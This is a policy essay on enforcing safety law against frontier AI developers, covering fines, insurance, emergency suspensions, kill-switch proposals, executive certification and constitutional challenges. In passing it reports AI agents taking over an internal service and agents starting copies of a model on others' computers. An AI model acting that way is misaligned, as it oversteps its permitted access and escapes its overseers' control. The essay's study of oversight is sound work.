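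EPA's method does not divide by p. Recovering the $450 million would remove Alder's gain only if it was caught. To deter Alder, the gravity component would have to add more than another $450 million. If a regulator set it at $600 million, the total would be $1.05 billion. A 10% discount on the gravity component for cooperating after the discovery would reduce the total to $990 million, which is still enough. A 30% discount would reduce it to $870 million, and Alder could expect to come out slightly ahead by breaking the rule and cooperating once caught.

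Congress should copy the two-part structure and require the gravity component to reflect how often similar violations go undetected. Existing AI laws do very little of this. California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.15 bases the amount on the severity of the violation but gives no method for measuring severity, and the July text of the FRONTIER Act lists no factors for setting the amount.

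### What fines have done in practice

The most encouraging evidence comes from American pulp and paper mills, which need permits to discharge waste into rivers. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, found that one additional fine for a water pollution violation cut the statewide violation rate by about two thirds in the following year. The fine deterred other mills almost as much as the mill that paid it, evidently because their managers learned that the regulator was serious.

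The two-thirds figure is large partly because violations were already rare. Around 98% of mills met their limits on the main pollutants in an average month, so a two-thirds cut would lower the violation rate from about 2% to below 1%. The mills also regularly measured and reported their discharges, which made violations easy to see. Frontier developers don't yet face comparable monitoring. Still, the finding matters for a new AI regulator with no reputation, because its first fine could change what every developer expects, even if it were well below the maximum.

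Fines can also increase the behavior they penalize. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini describe an experiment at ten daycare centers in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks of observation, six of the centers began fining parents 10 shekels, a little under $3, for collecting a child at least ten minutes late. Late pickups rose to almost twice their earlier rate. When the centers dropped the fine in the seventeenth week, parents kept coming late at the higher rate.

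The economists' explanation is that parents had felt obliged to be punctual and came to see lateness as a service they could buy. A $1 million fine might have a similar effect on a developer. *Simple summary of AI safety laws*, an online guide, says a company could pay California's fine and go on ignoring the law ("if you pay up, you can carry on"), although the state could fine it again for each violation.

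The daycare result is weaker evidence about companies than it may appear, because a parent who keeps a teacher waiting feels guilty in a way that a corporation does not, and nobody tested a fine of $300. The experiment shows that a fine too small to deter can be worse than none, but it gives no reason to think that a large fine would increase violations. Legislators could also reduce the risk that a developer treats the fine as permission to skip the test by requiring it to run the test even after paying.

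Evidence on very large corporate penalties is thinner because researchers cannot assign billion-dollar fines at random. In *Cartels as Rational Business Strategy* (2012), John Connor and Robert Lande compared penalties for price-fixing cartels with the cartels' illegal profits. They calculated that American sanctions, including fines, damages and prison terms, were only 9% to 21% as large as needed to deter price fixing. The result depends on how many cartels escape detection, which nobody knows exactly, but it suggests that fines that seem enormous can still leave the offense profitable.

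Facebook's share price rose slightly on the day in 2019 that newspapers reported its $5 billion privacy settlement. Facebook had told investors that April that it might owe between $3 billion and $5 billion, so they already expected a fine of about that size. The rise shows that the settlement was no worse than shareholders had feared, but it doesn't prove that the fine was painless.

Damage to a company's reputation could make up for a small fine. If Alder would lose $400 million in business once the violation became public, the fine would need to exceed only $500 million. John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo measured such losses for British companies in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017). On average, a company's market value fell by almost nine times the penalty. But share prices did not fall when the misconduct hurt outsiders rather than customers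 or investors.

Catastrophic accidents would mostly hurt people who aren't the developer's customers, so deterring a developer from skipping a bioweapons test may take the full fine. Regulators can leave it to the market to punish a developer that loses its customers' files.

Researchers disagree about whether raising the probability of punishment (p) or the size of the fine (F) deters more. *Certainty of Punishment*, a study of environmental enforcement, reports that data from real offenders tend to favor certainty, while laboratory experiments have found that severity deters more. Becker pointed out that a risk-neutral offender would respond equally to a 10% rise in either. The disagreement matters less for frontier developers, because the fines in the current bills are too small to deter them even if every violation were detected.

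### Whether large fines would make developers too cautious

The main objection to very large fines is that a company may overreact to them. A developer that can't be sure what the rule requires will delay useful models, run tests that reveal nothing and let lawyers overrule engineers. Polinsky and Shavell accept that where courts make mistakes, companies can take excessive precautions to avoid being wrongly found at fault, and some can give up a worthwhile activity altogether.

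Suppose Alder has done everything the law requires but still faces a 5% chance that a court will fine it by mistake. With a $900 million fine, the expected loss is $45 million, so Alder would accept a delay of up to four and a half days to remove the risk. With a $5 billion fine, it would accept up to 25 days. If the model helped doctors or caught software flaws, that delay would matter to a lot of people.

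Court errors also weaken deterrence. If courts wrongly clear 10% of the violators that the government catches, and would wrongly fine 5% of innocent companies in the same position, obeying the law gives a company less protection. Alder's fine would then have to exceed $450 million ÷ (0.5 × 0.85), or about $1.06 billion. Raising fines to make up for these errors makes companies' excessive caution worse.

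The objection is therefore much stronger against large fines for vague duties than for clear ones. A developer knows whether it ran a required test and is unlikely to be wrongly found in violation, but it may not know whether a court will find its safeguards "adequate". Congress could reserve the highest fines for clear violations, such as skipping a required test or falsifying a score, and set lower fines for good-faith errors of judgment.

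Some caution beyond what the law requires may be welcome. After fines rose, paper mills that were already within their limits cut their discharges further, which was good for the rivers. The public loses little when a mill pollutes less, because the mill still makes paper, but people lose the use of a finished model when its developer holds it back.

Very high maximum fines can also be hard to impose. Becker noted that judges and juries may be reluctant to convict when the punishment is severe, which would lower p as F rose. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that regulators find it hard to justify stringent penalties for isolated failures, because no system of governance can prevent every failure. The US Constitution's ban on excessive fines is a further limit.

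Keeping fines for lesser violations well below the maximum also leaves room to punish worse ones more heavily. If skipping a safety test and faking its result carried the same penalty, a developer that had already skipped the test would risk nothing more by publishing an invented score. Economists call the solution marginal deterrence, which means setting a higher penalty for each worse violation.

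### Harm greater than a company's assets

A company cannot pay more than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that somebody with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one. For the developer described earlier, with $300 billion in assets and a model that could cause $3 trillion in damage, the harm formula gives a fine of $6 trillion when p is one half, which would deter no better than a fine of $300 billion.

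The real limit is probably lower. Much of an AI company's value comes from the profit investors expect, and those expectations would fall if its model had just caused a disaster. A company valued at $1.25 trillion the day before the disaster might have only a fraction of that to pay with.

The government can partly avoid this problem by penalizing the dangerous act instead of the harm. Polinsky and Shavell compare fining a company for storing chemicals in a substandard tank with fining it after the tank leaks. The first fine can be much smaller because most substandard tanks never leak. If skipping a test creates a 1% chance of $3 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $30 billion and the matching fine is $60 billion, which a company with $300 billion could pay.

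A fine meant only to stop the company from skipping the test can be smaller still. Alder compares the fine with what it gains by skipping the test, so any fine above $900 million should be enough, however terrible the accident would be. This is the strongest argument for fining developers over missed evaluations before anybody is hurt, but such fines cover only the dangerous acts that lawmakers or regulators have thought to prohibit.

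A fault standard such as negligence also works better than strict liability when a developer's assets are limited. Suppose a $2 billion safeguard would cut the chance of the $3 trillion accident from 1% to 0.5%, preventing $15 billion in expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for an accident whether or not it had bought the safeguard, but it could lose at most $300 billion. The safeguard would reduce its expected loss by only 0.5% of that, or $1.5 billion, so the developer wouldn't buy it. Under negligence, a developer that bought the safeguard would owe nothing after an accident. It would avoid the full $3 billion in expected liability, so the safeguard would be worth buying.

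None of this does much to deter a developer that has little money. A research laboratory with $200 million left would lose at most $200 million, whatever the official fine. If it hoped to gain $450 million from an early release and p was one half, it would go ahead. EPA's approach would make the fine smaller still, because the agency considers ability to pay and uses a program called ABEL to estimate it, according to the EPA's *Penalty and Financial Models*. This leniency is humane toward a struggling factory, but it would be a mistake for a laboratory with a model that could help somebody make a weapon.

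Congress could require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets or carry liability insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that risk-based premiums make a developer pay for the risk of a distant loss every year, while it still has money. Insurance would have to be compulsory, because a company has no reason to insure against damages it could never pay.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warned that both requirements can exclude companies that lack money but would be safe. He also found that insurance makes companies more careful only if the insurer can observe how careful they are. Otherwise they take less care because the insurer will pay. An insurer can check whether a building has sprinklers, but judging whether Alder's safeguards would stop a determined attacker would be much harder. No insurer could cover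 a $3 trillion loss, but a smaller requirement, perhaps $10 billion in coverage, would still make developers pay in advance for serious accidents short of a catastrophe. Some laboratories would be unable to buy this coverage. Excluding them would be right if their models were too dangerous to insure, but a serious mistake if insurers just had too little data to set a price.

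## Orders, suspensions and personal liability

If Alder, the hypothetical developer with the biology exam, paid $900 million for launching a model with weak safeguards, the safeguards would be just as weak the next day. Officials need other sanctions to get them rebuilt, to take the model offline in the meantime, and to reach the people who decided to launch. The July text of the FRONTIER Act includes only some of these:

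| Sanction | What it can do that a fine can't | Position under the July text |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective order | Require a named repair by a set date | No separate power |
| Court injunction | Make further disobedience contempt of court | Available for breaches of the reporting and verification duties |
| Suspension of a model | Stop the danger while the two sides argue | Only for an imminent catastrophic risk |
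| Loss of license or registration | End the right to operate | Verifiers can lose a license; developers can't lose their registration |
| Exclusion from federal contracts | Take away a customer | Left to existing procurement rules |
| Monitor | Put an outsider inside the company for years | Not mentioned |
| Executive certification | Make a named person answer for a statement | Not required |
| Criminal charges | Send a person to prison | Only for willfully violating an emergency order |

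The missing corrective order is the most serious gap. A judge could order Alder to give an exam it promised in its framework, because the bill allows injunctions "ensuring compliance" with its duties. But the bill doesn't clearly require Alder to carry out a verifier's recommended fix, so the judge would have little basis for ordering Alder to rebuild its safeguards.

A large developer must register to operate, but registration is more like a filing requirement than a license. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the Under Secretary can't reject or cancel a disclosure statement on safety grounds, so Alder could stay registered by filing an accurate form and paying the fee.

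Under existing law, agencies can suspend a contractor during an investigation or bar it from new contracts, usually for up to three years. The Environmental Protection Agency suspended BP in November 2012 over the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and lifted the suspension in March 2014, after BP agreed to five years of ethics and safety conditions and an independent auditor. These sanctions are weaker when the government can't easily replace the supplier, which may be true of a developer whose models run on classified military networks.

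### The emergency procedure

Suppose the Secretary of Commerce learns, perhaps from a verifier's referral, that people are using Alder's model to plan a biological attack. The bill's emergency procedure would run as follows:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Alder gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
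2. The Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 June. It takes effect immediately and lasts at most 45 days, until 16 July. It must describe the risk, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them.
3. Alder has 10 days, until 11 June, to request a hearing. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of receiving the request.
4. At the hearing, Alder can see all the information behind the order, and the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports it.
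5. To keep the restrictions, the Secretary must make a full written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time.
6. Alder can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then appeal. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it.
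7. The Secretary must rescind the order once Alder meets its conditions or the risk is no longer imminent. Alder can apply for rescission, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.
8. Anyone who willfully violates an order, or directs someone else to, can get up to 10 years in prison.

If the Secretary issued the final order on 15 July, it would expire on 13 October. Alder's model could therefore be offline for 134 days before the Secretary had to justify the suspension again.

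The Office of Rep. Trahan says the government bears the burden of justifying the order at the hearing, but the government needs only "adequate evidence", which the bill doesn't define. In federal contracting, the phrase means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is less than showing that something is more likely than not. That standard is sensible for a decision made overnight but too low for a final order, which the Secretary issues after weeks of investigation. The hearing officer also works for the Secretary, whose order is in dispute.

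The requirement for technical evidence is also weak. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before making a full finding, but only if the Secretary has already published methods for one. A Secretary who never published any methods could suspend models without producing an assessment. Congress should require the Secretary to publish the methods by a fixed date.

The bill also keeps ordinary legal challenges out of court until the Secretary issues a final order. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse on 16 July instead, Alder would have lost 45 days of sales and might never get a judge to decide whether the order was lawful, except on constitutional grounds. An official could use such an order to punish a disfavored company or help its competitor. Letting a judge consider, after two weeks, a request to lift the order would reduce that danger without delaying the first response.

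Some of the deadlines favor the developer. If the Secretary didn't decide Alder's hearing by 16 July, the provisional order would lapse and the Secretary couldn't issue a final one. Nor could the Secretary issue a second provisional order on the same facts. A department with few technical staff could lose a justified suspension by missing the deadline.

Senators have also discussed a power to block the release of models judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Blocking a release would disrupt users less than withdrawing a model they already depend on, but it would not address dangers that appear after launch.

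### Models that people have already copied

An emergency order works best on a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can switch it off. It works badly once other people have the weights. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers, somebody posted the weights online. Meta asked websites to remove copies but could not recover them all.

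The bill partly addresses this problem. An emergency order automatically covers modified versions of the suspended model and new models trained largely on its outputs. It binds Alder, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and acts together with them, such as a cloud company that keeps running the model for Alder. But the order wouldn't apply to a stranger running a downloaded copy, who isn't acting together with Alder, and a thief would ignore it anyway.

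After a leak, an order could still stop Alder from publishing improved versions or guidance on using the leaked one. That might slow the spread, but officials would probably accomplish more by protecting likely targets, for example by helping hospitals fix vulnerable software.

The Secretary should act before the weights become public. The Secretary could let Alder keep selling access through its servers while forbidding it to publish the weights, because an order can restrict particular "channels of access". However, a developer may publish its launch report at the same time as the weights, so the government might have no warning. Requiring 30 days' notice before a developer releases a frontier model's weights would give officials time to review the release.

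Even a developer that controls its weights may have trouble finding every running copy of its model, especially if agents have started copies on other people's computers. The July shutdown bill, sponsored by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would address this by requiring the most powerful models to have a "kill switch", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the bill covers. The requirement would be most useful if developers had to rehearse a shutdown, so that they could find any faults in the switch before an emergency.

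### What users lose in a sudden withdrawal

A suspension can be abrupt. In June 2026, Anthropic took two models offline because of an export-control letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow way to bypass the safeguards, which it said exposed only abilities that other public models already had.

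Roll Call reported that Anthropic shut out Americans too because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls for checking nationality in real time. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary tailor an order to particular people or uses, but tailoring helps only if the developer can distinguish those people or uses from others.

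The cost to users depends heavily on what they can use instead. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available. Suppose Alder's model is worth $100 million a day to its users. A 45-day suspension would cost them $4.5 billion if they had no substitute, but $900 million if an older model gave them 80% of the value. If the feared accident would do $3 trillion in damage, the suspension would have to reduce its probability by more than 0.15 percentage points to be worthwhile in the first case, and by more than 0.03 percentage points in the second.

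Some users need the model more than those averages indicate. A bank could lose the agent that monitors its network for intruders while attackers might have access to a different model. An order has to include a timeline for compliance, so the Secretary could give such users longer to switch, or could exempt them. It would help even more if developers kept an older model ready and hospitals and utilities practiced working without the newest one.

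Anthropic also said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The FRONTIER Act comes much closer to that than the June letter did, because the developer would get written reasons and see the evidence. But the June restrictions lasted only 18 days, and under the bill a suspension of that length could begin and end before the Secretary had to decide a hearing. No court would have reviewed the evidence by then.

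### The enforcement pyramid

Most violations don't call for a shutdown. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed that regulators start with persuasion, escalate only when a company fails to respond, and ease off if it starts cooperating. Their enforcement pyramid has persuasion, which the regulator uses most, at the base, followed by warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, license suspension and finally license revocation.

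The lower levels of enforcement take few resources and preserve the goodwill of companies that intend to comply. They work partly because companies know that harsher penalties can follow. Ayres and Braithwaite also warned that a regulator with only a drastic penalty will rarely be able to use it, because it would be out of proportion to almost every offense.

Suppose Alder's testers find a way around its biology safeguards, and Alder keeps putting off the repair. Adapted to a frontier developer, the pyramid might work like this:

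1. The regulator's engineers discuss the problem with Alder's and ask for a repair plan within two weeks.
2. No plan arrives, so the regulator sends a formal warning to Alder's board.
3. Alder makes a partial repair that fails a retest. The regulator issues a corrective order with a deadline, and the chief executive must certify when the work is done.
4. Alder misses the deadline, and daily fines begin.
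5. After another month, a court orders the repair and appoints a monitor at Alder's expense. Federal agencies stop giving Alder new contracts.
6. Alder releases a stronger model with the same flaw. The regulator suspends both models until the monitor confirms the repair.
7. An executive secretly keeps one of the models running, and prosecutors charge that executive.
8. If Alder goes back to ignoring known risks after all this, it loses permission to train or release frontier models.

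The July text would support the first two steps, since nothing stops an official from asking or warning. It would support the fourth only if Alder had broken a listed duty, the sixth only if the risk was imminent, and the seventh if the executive defied an emergency order. The third and eighth steps, and much of the fifth, would need new powers. If a developer followed every procedure but left a known flaw in place, officials would have few options between a warning and an emergency suspension, and would be tempted either to do nothing or to interpret "imminent" too broadly.

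The pyramid suits companies that deal with the same regulator for years, but escalation takes time, which a regulator may not have with a frontier model. The Hugging Face break-in began three days after OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken over an internal service. If the FRONTIER Act had been in force and the takeover counted as a loss of control, OpenAI's 72-hour report would have been due the day the break-in began. A regulator must therefore be able to go straight to suspension when the danger is imminent. For slower dangers, a fixed deadline at each level would stop a timid or friendly official from staying at the lowest one indefinitely.

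### Executive certification under Sarbanes-Oxley

Certification makes it harder for an executive to claim ignorance. After the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of every public company to sign its quarterly and annual reports. They certify that, as far as they know, the report contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls and told the auditors about serious weaknesses. An executive who knowingly signs a false certification can go to prison for up to 10 years, or 20 if the violation is willful.

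Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found in a 2008 study that companies manipulated their accounting estimates less after the act passed, but more often managed earnings through real business decisions, such as cutting research spending to reach a profit target. An executive can truthfully certify the accounts of a company that does this. The act also created a new regulator for auditors, among other reforms, so the study can't show how much of either change came from certification.

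In the summer of 2002, the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the executives of several hundred large companies to certify their recent accounts. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem found that share prices hardly reacted, which suggests that investors learned little from the certifications.

Criminal cases have been hard to win. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive charged under the act. Five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to their part in the fraud, but a jury acquitted Scrushy in 2005 after he said they had hidden it from him.

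For AI, certification should cover facts that an executive can check, since nobody could honestly certify that a frontier model is safe. Alder's chief executive could certify that the company ran every exam in its framework, that the launch report matches the results, and that the auditor has seen every unresolved objection from the safety staff. The FRONTIER Act already requires the verifier's lead partner to sign each assessment and certify its accuracy, so it is odd that nobody at the developer has to sign anything comparable.

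Sarbanes-Oxley also suggests that if executives had to certify exam scores, a developer might drop an exam it expected to fail and truthfully certify the rest. Certification should therefore be required alongside minimum testing requirements.

### The Boeing prosecution

The Justice Department's case over the 737 MAX shows how a criminal charge against a large company can weaken at each stage. In January 2021 the department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the Federal Aviation Administration about the MCAS software. The same day, it filed a deferred prosecution agreement, which meant it would later drop the charge if Boeing kept its promises. Boeing admitted responsibility and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines. It also promised to improve its compliance program, but the department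 didn't require an independent monitor, so Boeing reported on its own progress.

On 5 January 2024, two days before the three-year term of Boeing's agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice ended, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. That May, the department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up and enforce an adequate program to prevent and detect fraud, according to the department's online case record, *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

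Boeing then agreed to plead guilty and accept a monitor. In December 2024 Judge Reed O'Connor rejected that deal, objecting to a diversity provision for choosing the monitor and to the court's limited role in overseeing the monitor. The Justice Department signed a non-prosecution agreement in May 2025 instead of going to trial. It promised to drop the charge in exchange for $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending. Boeing would hire its own compliance consultant rather than have a monitor.

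Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Avoids US Criminal Charge in 737 Max Jet Crash Case* (2025) reported that O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025 but criticized the agreement. He held that the department had not acted in bad faith and had given adequate reasons.

Some of the victims' families challenged both agreements. A three-judge Fifth Circuit panel ruled against them on 31 March in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). It held that their challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because Boeing's breach had ended that agreement, and that it had no power under the victims' rights law to review the merits of the dismissal. The same court had called the families' challenge premature in 2023, as their lawyer complained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026). In April the families asked the full court to reconsider, according to Chiem's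 *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal* (2026). The department can still refile the charge if Boeing breaks the latest agreement.

Boeing paid large sums and admitted responsibility, and prosecutors avoided a trial they might have lost. But the penalty for breaking the first agreement was a second agreement, with no conviction and no monitor. A conviction could also have endangered Boeing's military contracts, which would have hurt the government too. The same problem could arise with a frontier developer that supplies the armed forces. An agreement with such a company should include an independent monitor from the first day and state in advance the penalty for a breach.

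Holding individuals responsible was no easier. Prosecutors charged only one person, former Boeing chief technical pilot Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Boeing's directors settled a shareholder suit over the crashes for $237.5 million in 2021, but their insurers paid. In August 2026 a Delaware judge dismissed a separate suit over the safety problems that led to the Alaska Airlines blowout, according to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*.

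### Whether personal liability drives away candor and talent

The Forkner case supports a serious objection to personal liability. Prosecutors relied on messages in which he told a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. A researcher at Alder who read about the case might stop putting doubts in writing, and auditors depend on such records. Liability can also fall on staff well below the people who set the deadlines. After Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests, an American court sentenced James Liang, an engineer who had cooperated with investigators, to 40 months in prison.

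The strictest form of personal liability would probably damage candor the most. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who had been fined $250 over rats in a company warehouse. Prosecutors didn't have to prove that he intended the violation, only that he had the authority to prevent or correct it and failed to. That rule makes some sense for food storage, where a rat infestation is easy to recognize as a violation. Experts disagree about what makes an AI safeguard adequate, so an executive could be convicted for relying on a safeguard that he honestly believed was adequate.

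Knowingly faking a safety result can already lead to prison in the food industry. In 2015 a federal judge sentenced Stewart Parnell, who ran the Peanut Corporation of America, to 28 years after his company shipped food contaminated with salmonella and gave customers false laboratory certificates. The threat of prison for similar fraud would drive few honest researchers out of AI.

Limited evidence suggests that greater legal risk mainly makes experienced people more expensive to hire, though it deters some. James Linck, Jeffry Netter and Tina Yang found in a 2009 study that after Sarbanes-Oxley, premiums for directors' liability insurance doubled and directors' pay rose, especially at smaller companies. Serving executives also became less likely to join other companies' boards. The accounting scandals that prompted the law may explain part of these changes. AI researchers are more mobile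 than directors, and some could move to a country with milder laws.

Personal liability could improve candor if it fell on the right people. A chief executive who had to certify Alder's exam results would want written proof that the tests took place, which would give the safety team more influence before a launch. But if executives were liable only for what they knew, the same executive might prefer not to hear bad news. The certification should therefore state that the executive asked the safety team for its unresolved objections and passed the answers to the auditor.

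Congress could reasonably reserve prison for people who knowingly falsify safety results or willfully defy an order. It should protect researchers who record a doubt or report a mistake promptly, even if their judgment turns out wrong. For executives who are careless rather than dishonest, losing a bonus or being barred from running a frontier developer would be more proportionate than a criminal charge.

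## Constitutional limits on federal penalties

A developer facing a nine-figure fine or a suspended model would probably challenge the law itself. The Supreme Court has settled many of the general rules a judge would apply. But no federal safety penalty for frontier developers exists, so no court has applied those rules to one, and any view of how the FRONTIER Act would fare in court is a prediction.

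### Would the developer get a jury?

The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in "Suits at common law", meaning the kind of cases that courts of law, rather than courts of equity, once heard. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined a hedge fund manager $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before its own judge. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that he had a right to a jury, because only courts of law could once impose penalties meant to punish, and because securities fraud closely resembles common-law fraud.

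Agencies can still impose some fines without a jury. *Atlas Roofing* (1977) allowed this for workplace safety rules with no common-law equivalent, and *Jarkesy* did not overrule it. If Congress let the Commerce Department fine Alder, the hypothetical developer with the biology exam, in the department's own proceedings, Alder would probably still be entitled to a jury if it were accused of publishing a false score, which resembles fraud, or of failing to take reasonable care, which resembles negligence. The department would have a better argument for proceeding without a jury if it fined Alder for publishing its framework late, since the common law had no such duty.

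The U.S. Supreme Court issued the next major ruling, *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.*, on 4 June 2026. The Federal Communications Commission had ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for failing to take reasonable steps to protect customers' location data. The Court upheld the commission's penalty procedure 8–1 because the orders weren't binding. If a company refused to pay, the Justice Department would have to sue and prove the whole case to a jury without relying on the commission's findings. In the meantime, the company would owe no interest, and the commission couldn't use the unpaid order against it.

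The FRONTIER Act avoids the jury problem more simply. The Under Secretary can't impose a fine, so the U.S. attorney general or a state attorney general has to sue. Under *Tull v. United States* (1987), Alder could ask for a jury to decide whether it broke the law, but the judge would set the amount of any fine.

One drawback is delay, since a federal civil case that reaches trial often takes about three years. If Alder earns 10% a year on its money, the fine would have to be about a third larger to deter as well as an immediate one. The Justice Department might also decline to sue. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) notes that the department would weigh its own resources and priorities even if the agency had found a violation.

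Agency proceedings aren't always faster than jury trials. The Federal Communications Commission issued its final orders on the misuse of location data in 2024, six years after news reports exposed it. Jury trials also delay the collection of penalties more than they delay efforts to stop a danger, because a judge can issue an injunction without a jury, and a temporary one can take effect within days or weeks.

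Congress could recover some of the lost speed by letting the Under Secretary issue nonbinding penalty notices, as the Federal Communications Commission does. Alder could pay or wait for a trial, and a company that expected to lose would often pay, though perhaps less often now that the Court has confirmed that such orders aren't binding. Congress could also let the Under Secretary's own lawyers sue, an option the Congressional Research Service describes for agencies in general.

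### Can the government make a developer publish its risk assessments?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts use for compelled disclosures:

- Under **strict scrutiny**, the law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws survive.
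- Under **intermediate scrutiny**, which applies to commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and not be more extensive than necessary.
- Under the **Zauderer test**, the government can require purely factual and uncontroversial statements if they are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws survive.

The last test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised "no fee unless you win" to warn clients that they might still owe court costs.

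A developer would rely on *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment* describes the California law at issue, which made social media companies report how their terms of service dealt with categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied strict scrutiny because the law made companies take positions on politically charged subjects. But the court suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their existing policies.

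The closest ruling on AI so far provisionally favors the government. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. He applied intermediate scrutiny and warned that xAI might still win later. On appeal, California has argued that such disclosures are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

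A climate case decided on 9 November, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, may matter more for safety reports. A divided Ninth Circuit panel considered two California laws and held that the state could probably make companies report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. Those emissions are facts, and reporting them doesn't require a company to "attribute culpability" or endorse the state's policy, according to the opinion quoted in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026).

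The panel came to the opposite conclusion about reports on climate-related financial risk. Companies would have had to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and judge how climate change should affect their strategy. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the panel saw these as value-laden judgments on a politically contested subject. The panel applied strict scrutiny and held that the law probably failed that test.

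If other courts followed *Sanchez*, the FRONTIER Act's publication duties might fare as follows:

| What a developer must publish | Nearest comparison | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Exam scores | Emissions from a company's own operations | Probably valid |
| Safety framework | Content policies that a company already has | Probably valid if it describes practices |
| Assessment of catastrophic risk | Climate-risk reports | Uncertain |
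| Verifier's critical report | None close | Most vulnerable |

On risk assessments, the government could reply that biological-weapons risk is less politically divisive than climate policy, and that Alder would be publishing its own analysis of its own product. Alder would answer that the probability of a catastrophe is a prediction on which experts disagree.

The requirement to publish verifiers' reports is harder to defend. The U.S. House text makes a very large developer post a redacted copy of its verifier's assessment on its own website. Alder might have to publish another company's opinion that the benefits of Alder's model don't outweigh the danger. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may be more cautious about disclosures that undercut a company's message. The bill could avoid most of this problem by having the Under Secretary publish the report, since the verifier already sends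 the office a copy.

Congress should ask developers to report facts, such as which tests they ran, the scores and what they did next. Developers could still give forecasts to officials and verifiers in confidence. That wouldn't remove every objection, because in another 2024 case the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a requirement that companies give the state risk reports on request. But private reporting is a narrower way to inform a regulator than publication.

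The *Sanchez* panel also reasoned that California could have regulated emissions directly instead of requiring companies to write about climate risk. By the same logic, a law requiring adequate safeguards might be easier to defend than one requiring developers to write about them, even though it would restrict developers more.

xAI also argued in the training-data case that compelled disclosure takes its trade secrets without compensation. The FRONTIER Act reduces that risk by letting developers redact trade secrets from public reports.

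### Does blocking a model restrict speech?

No court has settled whether a model, or the text it produces, counts as its developer's speech. In a challenge to Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, xAI argued that developing a model is an "expressive act", according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. In a 2000 case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. But in May 2025, at an early stage of another case, a Florida judge declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

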